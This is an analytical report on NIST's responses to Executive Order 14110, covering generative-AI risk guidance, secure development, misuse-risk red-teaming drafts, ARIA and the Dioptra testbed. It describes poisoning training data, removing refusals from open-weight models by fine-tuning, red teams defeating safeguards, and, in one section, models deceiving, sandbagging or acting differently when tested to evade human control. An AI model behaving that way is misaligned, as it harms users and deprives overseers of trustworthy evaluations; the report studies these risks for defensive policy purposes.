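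According to Miller, the draft marked some entries as "foundational", meaning they were the minimum set of actions for managing the risks of generative AI. The tables in the final version have no such marking, perhaps because NIST wanted to avoid suggesting that some of the actions in a voluntary document were compulsory. This change may matter more to users, because a company with two people working on AI risk now has no indication of which of the 212 suggestions to take up first.

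### Why clause (i)(B) also names dual-use foundation models

Biden did not explain why clause (i)(B) named dual-use foundation models and clause (i)(A) did not, but the structure of section 4.1(a) suggests a reason. Clause (ii)(A) already asked for separate guidelines on managing these models, so the AI RMF companion did not need to cover them. No other item in the section asked for guidance on developing them securely, so if clause (i)(B) had named only generative AI, it would not have covered dual-use models that did not generate content.

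Security also matters more for these models because a thief who copies the weights of a dangerous model gets its capabilities and can try to strip out the safeguards. Section 4.2 required companies to report how they protected their weights, and SP 800-218A gives advice on protecting them. It recommends restricting access to weights and keeping them separate from training data, with further measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by more than one person, and computers with no connection to outside networks. It also suggests that companies consider preventing all human access to weights.

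The extra words in clause (i)(B) changed little in practice, because Booth and colleagues wrote no separate recommendations for dual-use models. A company training one of the world's most powerful models gets the same list of tasks as one fine-tuning a small image generator, and each is to decide what its own risks justify.

The other companion, AI 600-1, also covers dual-use dangers, since its 12 risks include weapons information and cyberattacks. In a footnote, NIST quotes only the first part of the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and omits the part about serious risks. Under that partial definition, almost any large general-purpose model would count as "dual-use". Booth and colleagues' glossary includes the risk element, so it is the better source for the definition.

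In the same footnote, NIST says it will generally use "generative AI" to mean generative foundation models. The order's definition had no such limit, so AI 600-1 is mainly about a subset of what the order calls generative AI.

### Checking training data for poisoning

SP 800-218A is a table of 48 tasks, grouped under 20 practices. Booth and colleagues took 39 of the tasks from the SSDF unchanged, modified three and added six. They rated each task as high, medium or low priority and added AI-specific comments to 38 of them. The comments are recommendations (things an organization should do), considerations (things it should think about doing) or plain notes.

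The one entirely new practice, PW.3, is to confirm the integrity of data before using it to train, test, fine-tune or align a model. It is meant mainly to guard against data poisoning, the deliberate tampering with training data.

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on code from public websites. An attacker has uploaded thousands of files with the same subtle flaw in their password checks, hoping the assistant will learn to reproduce it. Engineers who followed the original SSDF would review the company's own code, its tools and any software it had bought, but they might well find nothing wrong because the flaw is in the training data.

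Under PW.3 the company would have three more tasks:

- **PW.3.1 (high priority):** Analyze the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it, and reduce the risks as necessary.
- **PW.3.2 (medium):** Track where the data came from, when this is known, and record which data have no known origin.
- **PW.3.3 (medium):** Include adversarial samples, which are examples made to resemble an attack, in the training and testing data.

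For PW.3.1, Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the data's origin and integrity and choosing suitable ways to analyze it, such as anomaly detection and filtering. They also suggest having a person examine the data. In the example, the company might notice that thousands of files from a few recent accounts share the same password routine, and remove them. If the company missed the flaw and a customer found it later, the stored data would help trace the cause, as Booth and colleagues point out in a note on a later task.

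If a more careful attacker submitted the flawed files from many old accounts and made each one slightly different, the company could follow every recommendation and still not catch them. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the origin of data is not always known. They also describe their recommendations as the "what" and not the "how", and say NIST is considering adding implementation examples in a future version.

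The two companions are poorly cross-referenced on this subject. Booth and colleagues link PW.3.1 to three subcategories of the AI RMF: Measure 2.1, Manage 1.2 and Manage 1.3. But AI 600-1 gives actions only for Manage 1.3, and those actions concern decisions about releasing a model and whether risk controls are working. The entries in AI 600-1 that mention data poisoning are under Measure 2.7 and Manage 3.1, so a company using both documents has to connect them to PW.3.1 itself.

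### Did the companions promote consensus industry standards?

Neither companion resource is one of the "consensus industry standards" that Biden wanted to promote, so their contribution to that goal depends on whether they made it easier to agree on one.

The April drafts helped most with vocabulary. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Miller that they were not meant to be comprehensive or to solve problems. She said NIST was "laying more bricks in the wall" and helping people share a set of concepts. She also thought it "really quite heroic" that NIST had produced the drafts in six months with so little money and staff.

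Others have since reused NIST's lists of risks and tasks. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), which promotes open-source software in finance, includes the 12 risks in its AI governance framework, as its *NIST AI 600-1* shows. P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI version 1.1* matches the tasks in SP 800-218A to practices in P-SSCRM, a framework for managing risks in the software supply chain. This is evidence that people outside government found the lists useful, but not that they have agreed on a standard.

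NIST wrote the documents through an open process that did not require consensus. It gathered advice from the working group, written responses, input from a workshop on secure development and comments on the drafts, then made the final decisions on the text. For example, it cut the number of actions from more than 400 to 212. In a standards committee, members who wanted to keep the missing actions could have objected and expected an answer before the text became final.

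The content is also too loose to work as a standard. Booth and colleagues expect organizations to "adapt, customize, and omit items as necessary", and NIST lets each organization decide which actions in AI 600-1 apply to it. Two companies could both truthfully claim to follow AI 600-1 without taking any of the same actions, and an auditor could not fail either of them.

NIST had a good reason for not being stricter. AI 600-1 refers to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety", and Miller reported that NIST's draft plan for global standards warned against standards that "get ahead of the underpinning science". A fixed limit on confabulation would have been of little use in July 2024 if nobody could measure confabulation reliably across different uses. Voluntary guidance was probably the right form at that stage, and the order asked NIST only to promote standards.

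SP 800-218A served the aim better than AI 600-1. Its tasks have priorities, so a standards committee has an idea of where to start. Booth and colleagues also invited standards bodies to contact them and to map their own work to the profile through a NIST programme for such cross-references. The introduction to AI 600-1 has no such invitation.

SP 800-218A can also have an effect before any standards body acts. Booth and colleagues suggest that the buyer of an AI system could agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its part. P-SSCRM lists all three data tasks from PW.3 under "Security-related contract terms". A bank buying the coding assistant could therefore write the check for poisoned data into its contract, and the developer would then have a legal duty to that bank alone to carry it out.

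## Guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models

In section 4.1(a)(ii), Biden asked for guidelines to help AI developers, "especially" developers of dual-use foundation models, run red-team tests. Item (A) of that clause covers only dual-use foundation models, as does AI 800-1, the AI Safety Institute's draft. A developer therefore has to classify its model before it can tell whether the draft applies. It can follow SP 800-218A without classifying its model, because the tasks are the same for every developer.

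### Four hard cases for the definition

A model with 3 billion parameters trained only on genetic sequences would not be a dual-use foundation model, even if it were good at predicting which changes would make a virus more dangerous. Such a model may be a bigger threat than most chatbots, but its training data is not broad, it has too few parameters, and it has a narrow range of uses. Any one of these facts would exclude it, because the White House text joins the elements of the definition with "and".

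In their comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, warned that biological design tools might fall outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 self-supervised models with tens of billions of parameters, but only about 120 excluding narrow models, such as those trained solely on biological sequences. They asked NIST to say that parts of the guidance could suit biological design tools even if the definition did not cover them.

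The institute excluded "smaller, domain-specific models" in a note to the first draft, while acknowledging that people can misuse them too. It kept the exclusion in the second draft but moved slightly towards the request by adding that "relevant aspects" of the guidelines may help with the risks it left out.

A large chatbot with strong safeguards is an easier case, because the definition in Biden's order disregards safeguards. Later evidence supports this choice. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes testers using common techniques to get past the safeguards of four of the most widely used AI platforms.

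However, the rule applies only to safeguards that keep users from using a capability the model has. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data and the model never learns the skill, the model may well fall outside the definition. The institute's list of example safeguards includes both kinds, so some of the safeguards on it may affect how a model should be classified.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can download it and train the refusals away. If the model already had the dangerous capability, removing the refusals doesn't change its classification, because it met the definition of a dual-use foundation model with the refusals in place.

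The harder case is a model that lacks the skill until somebody adds it by fine-tuning (further training on new data). What matters then is whether someone could "easily" make the change. A fine-tuning run that costs a few hundred dollars and uses public data is surely easy, and one that needs secret data and a team of virologists surely isn't, but many real cases will lie between the two. The answer can also change after release if someone publishes a cheaper method. As the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out, a developer has very few ways to take a model back once its weights are widely available. The developer therefore has to judge before release what will be easy a year or two later.

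The last case is a capable general-purpose model that no one has tested for dangerous capabilities. The order's definition uses the word "exhibits", which could be read narrowly to mean that a model has a skill only once someone observes it. A company could then keep its model outside the definition by never testing it, which would defeat the definition's purpose. A better reading is that the definition covers what the model can do, so an untested model may meet it without anyone knowing.

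The developer therefore needs test results to find out whether the guidelines on testing apply to it. Biden avoided this problem in section 4.2 by asking for reports on "potential" dual-use foundation models. The institute avoided it by having developers compare a planned model with existing ones to estimate what it will be able to do before there is a model to test.

### Why the 10^26 threshold is not part of the definition

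The reporting threshold of 10^26 operations measures how much computing power went into training, which a company knows precisely. The definition is about how well the model performs at dangerous tasks, which the company may not know at all. The two can easily give different answers, as they do for these invented models:

| Model | Dual-use foundation model? | Above the interim reporting threshold? |
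|---|---|---|
| Biological model, 3 billion parameters, 5 × 10^23 operations | No | Yes |
| Safeguarded chatbot with dangerous skills, 500 billion parameters, 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model, 70 billion parameters, 8 × 10^24 operations, dangerous only after fine-tuning | Yes, if the fine-tuning is easy | No |
| Untested chatbot, 100 billion parameters, 3 × 10^25 operations | Unknown | No |

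The biological model is above the threshold because Biden set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This fits awkwardly with the rest of section 4.2, which is about companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. But the instruction on thresholds covers "any model" above them, so Biden probably wanted reports on some biological models that AI 800-1 does not cover.

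Schuett and colleagues wanted the threshold and the definition to match more closely. They suggested that NIST list models above 10^26 operations as likely to be included and image-only models as likely to be excluded, and leave some ambiguity about models in between. They thought that few models, if any, posed serious risks in 2024, but that companies unsure whether their models were included might be too cautious.

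The institute's second draft kept the order's definition and did not add a figure for computing power. The first draft had used "foundation models" as shorthand for dual-use foundation models, but its glossary defined "foundation model" separately, without the element of serious risk. Developers of harmless general-purpose models could therefore have concluded that the whole document applied to them. The second draft fixed this confusion by giving both terms a single glossary entry, "for the purposes of these guidelines only".

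### What clause (ii) asks for

The guidelines in clause (ii) had to include "procedures and processes" that would enable developers to run red-team tests, as well as general advice. For example, a guideline might be to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks before releasing it, while a procedure for that test would cover who does the testing, what access they have, how long they get, and how the developer decides whether the model has passed. The word "enable" also suggests a fairly practical document that a developer with little red-teaming experience could use to get started.

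Item (A) covers more than red-teaming and attacks. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women than to men has a trustworthiness problem even if nobody attacks or misuses it, and guidelines under item (A) would presumably be useful to its developer.

### The seven objectives of AI 800-1

The institute quoted item (A) and the opening of clause (ii) as its instruction, but narrowed the subject to "misuse risk", the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. Its examples include weapons development, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented.

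The draft is mainly for a model's initial developer, who has the most control over what the model can do, what safeguards it has and who can get access to it. In the first draft the institute set out seven objectives. Suppose a company is planning a new chatbot and worries that criminals might use it to find flaws in hospital software. Under the objectives it would do roughly the following:

1. **Anticipate potential misuse risk.** Write a "threat profile" that names the criminals, the skill they need from the model and what they would do with it. Estimate how much the model would help them compared with the tools they already have.
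2. **Establish plans for managing misuse risk.** Decide how much of this risk is unacceptable, and plan security and safeguards to stay below that level.
3. **Manage the risks of model theft.** Work out who might steal the model, and adjust or halt development until the risk of theft is under control.
4. **Measure misuse risk.** Test how good the model is at finding software flaws, starting with cheap automated tests, and have a red team attack the safeguards.
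5. **Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models.** Modify, delay or cancel the release if the risk is too high. Consider leaving a margin of safety, since criminals will keep learning after the release.
6. **Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment.** Monitor for misuse, protect employees who report problems, and pay outside researchers who find weaknesses.
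7. **Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk.** Publish regular reports on the tests and safeguards, and report incidents to public databases.

The institute divided these objectives into 21 practices, each with recommendations and a list of documents that would show what the developer had done. The practices are examples, and a developer may achieve an objective another way. In that case, the institute asks the developer to document the alternative in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well.

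### What the first draft tells developers about red-teaming

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives its main red-teaming advice in Practice 4.2, which covers whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards and use its dangerous capabilities. To justify concluding that an attacker is unlikely to misuse the model, a developer should verify that "an adequately resourced red team" cannot do so under realistic conditions. If the real task would be too dangerous, the team can attempt a safer substitute.

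The word "adequately" matters because a weak team's failure proves very little. In the hospital example, the company might expect five criminals to spend six months on an attack, which is 30 person-months of work. If it hires four testers for two weeks, they will do about two person-months. The institute recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's, and taking any gap into account when interpreting the result.

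The company can also narrow the gap by giving the testers more access to the model than criminals would have, making the task easier or splitting it into parts. If a team with these advantages still fails, that is much better evidence that criminals would fail too, but a success is harder to interpret because criminals would not have the same help. Overestimating the risk in this way is sensible when the goal is to avoid releasing a dangerous model.

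The rest of the advice is about making the test a fair one:

- Choose testers for their ability to achieve the goal, fix the goal in advance, and give them incentives to reach it.
- Use external experts who are "meaningfully independent" of the developer and have no reason to want the test to fail.
- Tell them at least as much about the system as an attacker could find out.
- Consider protecting them legally, for example by waiving terms of service that forbid attacks on the model.
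- State how long the results should remain valid, since new ways of defeating safeguards will become public.

Another recommendation is that testers try each level of access an attacker might have, from sending requests over the internet to holding the weights, and find the lowest level at which they succeed. The result can help the company decide how to release its model. If testers fail when they can only chat with the model but succeed once they can fine-tune it, the company could sell access to the chatbot but not to fine-tuning. It would also need to guard the weights well, because anyone who stole them could fine-tune the model.

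In other practices, the institute suggests repeating red-teaming after adding safeguards and using red teams to check whether the company's monitoring detects misuse. Under the objective on theft, it also mentions "cybersecurity red teams", which attack the company's computers rather than the model.

A company could use this guidance to write a decent contract with a testing firm. But the institute does not specify how many testers are enough, how to choose a substitute task for a given danger, or what success rate should stop a release. It gives part of the reason in its list of challenges: methods for evaluating safeguards are new, expertise on weapons is scarce, and imitating an attacker realistically may be dangerous or unethical. In July 2024 nobody could have written a reliable procedure for every kind of misuse, but the institute could have included a worked example for one.

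### The second draft of January 2025

The institute revised the document after more than 70 experts commented on it. NIST reported that the main changes were three new appendices, more emphasis on "marginal risk", and more material for open models and for companies other than the initial developer.

The appendices brought the draft closer to the procedures Biden had asked for. One describes existing ways to measure misuse risk. The others apply the guidelines to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological misuse. The material on chemical and biological misuse takes up 16 pages, compared with 17 for the entire main text of the first draft.

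The institute also weakened some of its advice on red-teaming. Developers no longer have to show that a capable red team failed to justify calling misuse unlikely. The institute instead advises them to "evaluate whether" such a team can succeed. It had also made a separate recommendation that testers be independent of the developer, but independence is now one of several factors to consider in choosing them, alongside expertise and diversity of perspectives.

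Other changes made the advice more precise. The developer should now define a measure of the team's success, and consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product to show how much the safeguards contribute. Any substitute task must also be at least as easy as the real harm, because testers who fail at an easier task would probably fail at the real attack too, while failure at a harder task would not show this.

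The biggest change outside red-teaming was to how a developer decides what is acceptable. Under the first draft, a developer would set a "risk threshold" for each threat profile, based on the likely impact. Schuett and colleagues objected to making deployment depend on such thresholds, which require estimating how probable and severe a harm is. They wanted NIST to allow for thresholds based on a model's capabilities and on whether the safeguards are adequate for them. NIST moved in that direction, and in the second draft a developer matches each capability it expects with the measures needed to control it.

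This is easier to put into practice, since a company can test a skill more easily than it can estimate the chance of an attack. But it makes it harder for an outsider to judge whether the company has accepted too much risk. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had instead asked for specific, quantitative thresholds that third parties would review.

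Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. The institute recommended this comparison in July and limited the whole document to marginal risk in January. The change matters most for open-weight models. A new model that is no better at finding software flaws than one already available for download could still meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but its developer would have little to do under the guidelines.

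That seems fair to any single developer. But existing models are part of the baseline, so each release raises it. If ten companies in turn release models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, each company could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk grew a great deal.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for guidelines suited to both closed and open-source models. In January 2025 the institute suggested releasing a model in stages, for example by offering it as an online service before publishing the weights. It also recommended that developers of open-weight models work with the websites that host their models to learn about misuse. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies that promotes open AI, welcomed the institute's approach to open models and wrote that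 NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

### Does AI 800-1 fulfil clause (ii)?

The claim that it does depends on several premises, which the wording of the clause makes it possible to check separately.

| What clause (ii) required | What AI 800-1 contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| "Establish" guidelines | Two public drafts | No |
| "Procedures and processes" for red-teaming | Practice 4.2, joined in January 2025 by appendices on measurement and on particular dangers | Partly |
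| Help for developers of AI, "especially" of dual-use foundation models | Advice for developers of dual-use foundation models | Mostly |
| (A): guidelines on assessing and managing | Objectives on both | Yes |
| (A): "safety, security, and trustworthiness" | Deliberate misuse and model theft | Partly |
| (B): testing environments | Nothing; NIST linked this item to its Dioptra software | Not by this document |

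The simplest objection is that the July text was only a draft. A defender could reply that the guidelines are voluntary, so a final version would not bind anyone either, and that developers could start using the draft the day it appeared. This is a good reply for item (A), where Biden asked for "coordinating or developing" guidelines, because NIST was plainly developing them.

The July 2024 draft was useful, but NIST had not yet "established" guidelines, as the order required, because the draft was still open to change. NIST had asked the public for changes and later made them. A company that hired outside testers in August 2024 because the draft recommended independence would have found five months later that independence was only one factor among several.

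Misuse is also narrower than safety and trustworthiness. The institute acknowledged this in the first draft, where it excluded bias, discrimination, hallucination and, in a note, accidental harms to public safety. It referred developers to other documents for the remaining risks, including the AI RMF and AI 600-1. A hospital worried about false summaries of patients' records would find AI 600-1 more useful than AI 800-1. Item (A) allows NIST to spread the work over several documents, because it uses the plural "guidelines" and the word "coordinating".

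This answers much of the objection, but if the AI RMF, AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 have to be read together, AI 800-1 alone does not fulfil item (A).

The order's definition of red-teaming includes searching for discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour, but Practice 4.2 is about attackers defeating safeguards. A developer testing whether its model gives biased hiring advice could use some of the recommendations, such as fixing the goal in advance. The central recommendation, matching the red team's resources to the attacker's, would not apply because there is no attacker.

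### The missing danger

The gap is widest for the third danger in Biden's definition, that a model might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. In its first draft, the institute treated this as a form of misuse. It listed the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", which suggests a person using the model to deceive others. In the second draft, the institute dropped that example but still quoted the full definition.

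Biden's phrase "human control" fits a machine better than a criminal using a model to hide from the police, since a criminal evades the law. Section 4.2 supports this reading, because its interim list of subjects for companies' reports includes self-replication. But Biden did not specify who would be evading control, so the criminal reading is possible, and one could defend the institute by arguing that the phrase is ambiguous.

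A stronger defence is that some of the practices would help anyway. A developer who predicts a model's capabilities, tests them repeatedly and releases the model in stages is more likely to notice if it behaves deceptively. But the tests in AI 800-1 are designed around a human opponent. The institute tells developers to get the best performance they can from a model during testing, so that they don't underestimate what an attacker could do with it. It does not discuss models that deliberately perform badly or behave well only during testing.

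AI 600-1 also omits the risk of a model escaping human control, and the AI RMF applies to it only as it does to any AI risk, so referring developers to these documents does not help.

Critics of the first draft noticed the omission but did not treat it as a breach of the order. MIRI acknowledged the focus on misuse and said future guidance was needed on accidents and "misalignment", in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy, in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, accepted that the practices met their intended aim. It called misalignment an equally important concern and encouraged NIST to write similar guidelines for it or expand the existing ones.

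That is a reasonable judgement of AI 800-1 as a document on misuse. It is too generous if AI 800-1 is read as an answer to item (A), because Biden asked for guidelines on managing the safety of a class of models that he had defined partly by this danger. Government guidance on the subject came much later, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), which has ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do not act as intended or authorized.

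The claim is therefore too strong. AI 800-1 was a serious draft of the part of clause (ii) that concerns deliberate misuse, and its red-teaming advice was sound but incomplete.

### Whether a final version exists

AI 800-1 seems never to have gone beyond its second draft. When NIST closed the comment period on 15 March 2025, people still expected a final version. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), dated 19 March, proposed five changes to "strengthen the final document", beginning with risk thresholds.

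There is no sign that NIST had published a final version of the guide by early December 2026. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a post on an AI auditing company's site, was updated in March 2026 and still treated the January 2025 draft as the latest version. It described the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with what NIST has done since.

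NIST lists two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 (on the statistics of evaluating language models) and AI 800-4 (on monitoring AI systems after deployment). Both overlap with objectives in AI 800-1, so NIST has made progress on parts of the subject but not on the general guidelines.

The institute's successor is also poorly placed to finish them. ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the successor's senior officials to the White House.

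NIST is still writing guidance. On 24 November 2026 it released a new draft for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI, and "uplift" is how much a model's help improves what people can do.) Measuring uplift is close to the main purpose of Objective 4 in AI 800-1, but the new draft has a different number, SP 2400-801, and is itself an initial public draft. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

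## The evaluation initiative and the testing environments

It is harder to check whether NIST did what clauses (i)(C) and (ii)(B) asked than to compare a finished document with the clause that asked for it. These two clauses mostly asked NIST to act, by launching an initiative on evaluating AI and by developing testing environments and helping make them available. NIST could be said to have launched the initiative when it announced it, when it tested the first system, or when it published something other people could use.

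NIST's records do not show which products were meant to fulfil which clauses. A single web page covered clause (i)(C), clause (ii)(B) and the red-teaming guidelines, and listed four products together: the NIST GenAI challenge, a programme called ARIA, Dioptra and the draft of AI 800-1. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), a progress sheet from October 2024, listed the agency's documents but left out GenAI, ARIA and Dioptra, probably because it was mainly about guidance.

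### Which programmes NIST counted towards clause (i)(C)

Stanford's tracker cited NIST GenAI, which NIST announced on 29 April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce called it "part of NIST's response" to the order but did not say which clause.

NIST launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) on 28 May. In a set of questions and answers about the programme, NIST (2024) described it as one of several evaluation initiatives that "partially addresses" clause (i)(C), so NIST did not think ARIA was enough by itself. The document does not name the other initiatives, but GenAI is the obvious candidate.

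### What GenAI and ARIA measured

GenAI's first challenge focused on telling human writing from machine writing. According to THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program* (2024), some entrants would submit "generators", which write human-like text, and others "discriminators", which try to detect it. NIST planned to use the findings in its advice on how AI companies should show the origin of their content.

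ARIA was about what happens when people use an AI system in realistic settings. NIST did not choose which systems to test, and organizations volunteered their own. For the pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organizations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with red teams and with ordinary users, in three scenarios that NIST (2025) describes as stand-ins for more serious risks:

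- **TV Spoilers.** The chatbot has to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. This stands in for keeping back private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner.** The chatbot has to respect the user's diet and preferences. This stands in for risks of personalization, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder.** The chatbot has to give accurate travel advice. This stands in for confidently stating false information.

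In one fixed prompt for TV Spoilers, a user asks about the series *Friends* but does not want to know about anything after episode 22 of season 4. A chatbot could fail by revealing a later event or by withholding something the user was allowed to know, so it could not pass by refusing to answer.

NIST combined the results into a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. In the published figures for one Meal Planner application, the annotators' answers to five questions for the fixed prompts became scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. For red-teaming, the annotators' score of 3.74 and the testers' own score of 3.05 averaged 3.39, and the same method gave 2.80 for ordinary users. The overall score was 6.30, the highest of the three results. The other two published examples also fit this rule of using the highest result, which prevents a good result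 in one kind of test from offsetting a bad one in another.

The judgements were difficult even on such tame subjects. Before NIST calibrated their answers, the annotators decided 185 times that a chatbot had broken its rules and 445 times that it had not, and 111 times they could not tell.

### Did either programme test cyber or biological capabilities?

Neither tested whether a model had dangerous capabilities. TV Spoilers came closest, because its spoilers stood in for "dangerous information," among other things, but it tested whether a safeguard held, not what the model could do. Whether a chatbot kept plots secret would not show whether it could write a working cyberattack or knew much biology.

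NIST had read the clause as covering these dangers. In its December 2023 request for information, it asked under clause (i)(C) how to measure whether AI worsens chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and whether it helps attackers find and exploit software vulnerabilities. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* said testing would begin with the risks in AI 600-1, which include both weapons information and cyberattacks, but the pilot did not test for either.

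GenAI, a programme on detecting machine-written text, can fairly be defended on the wording of the clause. The clause asked NIST to concentrate on capabilities that could do harm, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity only as examples. Disinformation is among the harms Biden listed at the start of the order, so the programme is relevant. But it would be odd to describe an initiative as focused on harmful capabilities if it left out both examples.

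A better defence is that the work was under way elsewhere in NIST, at the AI Safety Institute. The slides for a June 2024 meeting, *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), include a plan by the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for a new government capacity to test the most advanced models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security. This plan fits the clause much better than ARIA does, but it was for government staff to run tests, and the clause also asked for guidance and benchmarks. The institute did publish some guidance on measuring cyber and biological misuse in January 2025, in the appendices to the second draft of AI 800-1.

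The clause also mentions "auditing", which ARIA was not built for. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using it for oversight, reporting or certification.

NIST therefore launched an initiative before the deadline, as the clause required, but the two programmes it announced did not have the focus that the clause described. On an earlier version of its web page for these tasks, NIST wrote that it "will" develop red-teaming guidelines and "will" establish testing environments. In a version that was online after the July release, it changed both to the present tense, but still wrote that it "will create" guidelines and benchmarks on harms in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. This wording is only weak evidence that the guidelines and benchmarks were unfinished, because NIST also left in a promise to launch evaluation programmes after it had launched two.

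### Dioptra and the stop sign

Dioptra, the free software that NIST offered for clause (ii)(B), covers three kinds of attack. An evasion attack alters what the model sees, for example by putting a coloured patch on an object. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data. A privacy or "oracle" attack is an attempt to infer the training data, or the model's parameters, from the model itself.

In its July 2024 announcement, NIST gave the example of poisoned data that makes a model mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Suppose a carmaker wants to know how much damage this could do to its own sign-reading model. It imagines an attacker who adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, part of Dioptra's current documentation, has five steps, which the carmaker could follow like this:

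1. Write functions in the Python programming language to load the photographs, add the poisoned ones, train the model and count its mistakes.
2. Register these functions with Dioptra in a "plugin".
3. Define an "entrypoint", which is a workflow that uses the functions in a set order.
4. Create an experiment and attach the entrypoint to it.
5. Run a job, choosing settings such as the share of photographs to poison.

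Dioptra puts the job in a queue. A "worker", a self-contained software environment with the necessary tools, then runs it and records the results, according to NIST's *Architecture Overview*.

The carmaker would run the job once with clean data and once with poisoned data, and test both models on the same photographs. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Test photographs | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data | Loss |
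|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary stop signs | 490 right (98%) | 485 right (97%) | 1 point |
| 500 stop signs with the sticker | 490 right (98%) | 40 right (8%) | 90 points |

Dioptra is meant to produce results like those in the last column. NIST wanted users to learn how much an attack reduces a system's performance, and how often and in what circumstances the system would fail. Here the model fails almost only when the sticker is present, so a test on ordinary signs would have missed the problem. The carmaker could then repeat the job with less poisoned data, or add a defence such as filtering the data, and see how many of the 90 points the model recovers.

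A programmer could do all this without Dioptra, but using it makes experiments easier to repeat. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, the software automatically saves snapshots of everything an experiment uses so that someone else can repeat it.

However, the carmaker can only test attacks it has thought of. Dioptra can show how much damage a given kind of poisoning would do, but not whether somebody has already poisoned the data. The data checks in SP 800-218A are meant to detect that. A customer that buys a finished model and cannot retrain it could not run the poisoning test, though it could still try evasion attacks. This weakens NIST's suggestion that government agencies and smaller businesses could use Dioptra to check developers' claims.

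### Dioptra before the order

Dioptra was about three years old when NIST announced it in July 2024 as "new" and as one of two products appearing for the first time. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues had written a user guide for it, *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*, in 2021. NIST showed the first version to an advisory board on security and privacy in July 2022, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022).

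According to a NIST spokesperson in SC Media's *NIST releases open-source platform for AI safety testing*, open-source development began in 2022 and the software remained in an "alpha" or pre-release state until 26 July 2024. Version 1.0 added a web interface, user logins and a record of where every part of an experiment came from. So on day 270 NIST delivered the first full version of an existing tool.

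That is still a reasonable response to the clause, which called for "developing and helping to ensure the availability of" testing environments. A web interface makes a tool available to people who could not easily have used it before. Dioptra also fits the order's definition of a testbed, because its code is open and others can repeat the tests.

NIST's response to the clause's two other parts is less clear. One part called for the testing environments to support privacy-enhancing technologies as well. Dioptra could help, because a user could run a privacy attack on a model with and without such protection, but NIST did not mention this use in the July announcement.

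NIST was also supposed to coordinate with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. It repeated this duty on its web page but did not describe what either agency had contributed. The 12 people credited with the latest version of Dioptra on the Python Package Index, a public library of software, all have email addresses at NIST or MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The foundation launched its own AI test beds initiative on 23 July 2024, three days before NIST's release. The agencies may have coordinated by each building their own testing environments, but there is little sign that they worked together on Dioptra.

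### Image classifiers and language models

NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers, and SC Media reported that users could adapt it for other purposes such as speech recognition. NIST's *Why Dioptra* still uses attacks on "predictive AI" as its main example, illustrated with image classification.

Because Dioptra runs whatever Python code the user supplies, a user could in principle have it send a thousand hostile prompts to a chatbot and record the replies. The user would still have to judge the replies, which is the difficult part. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a program can count its mistakes. A chatbot asked for help with a cyberattack might refuse, give a vague answer or write something that works, and the user needs a reliable way to tell these apart.

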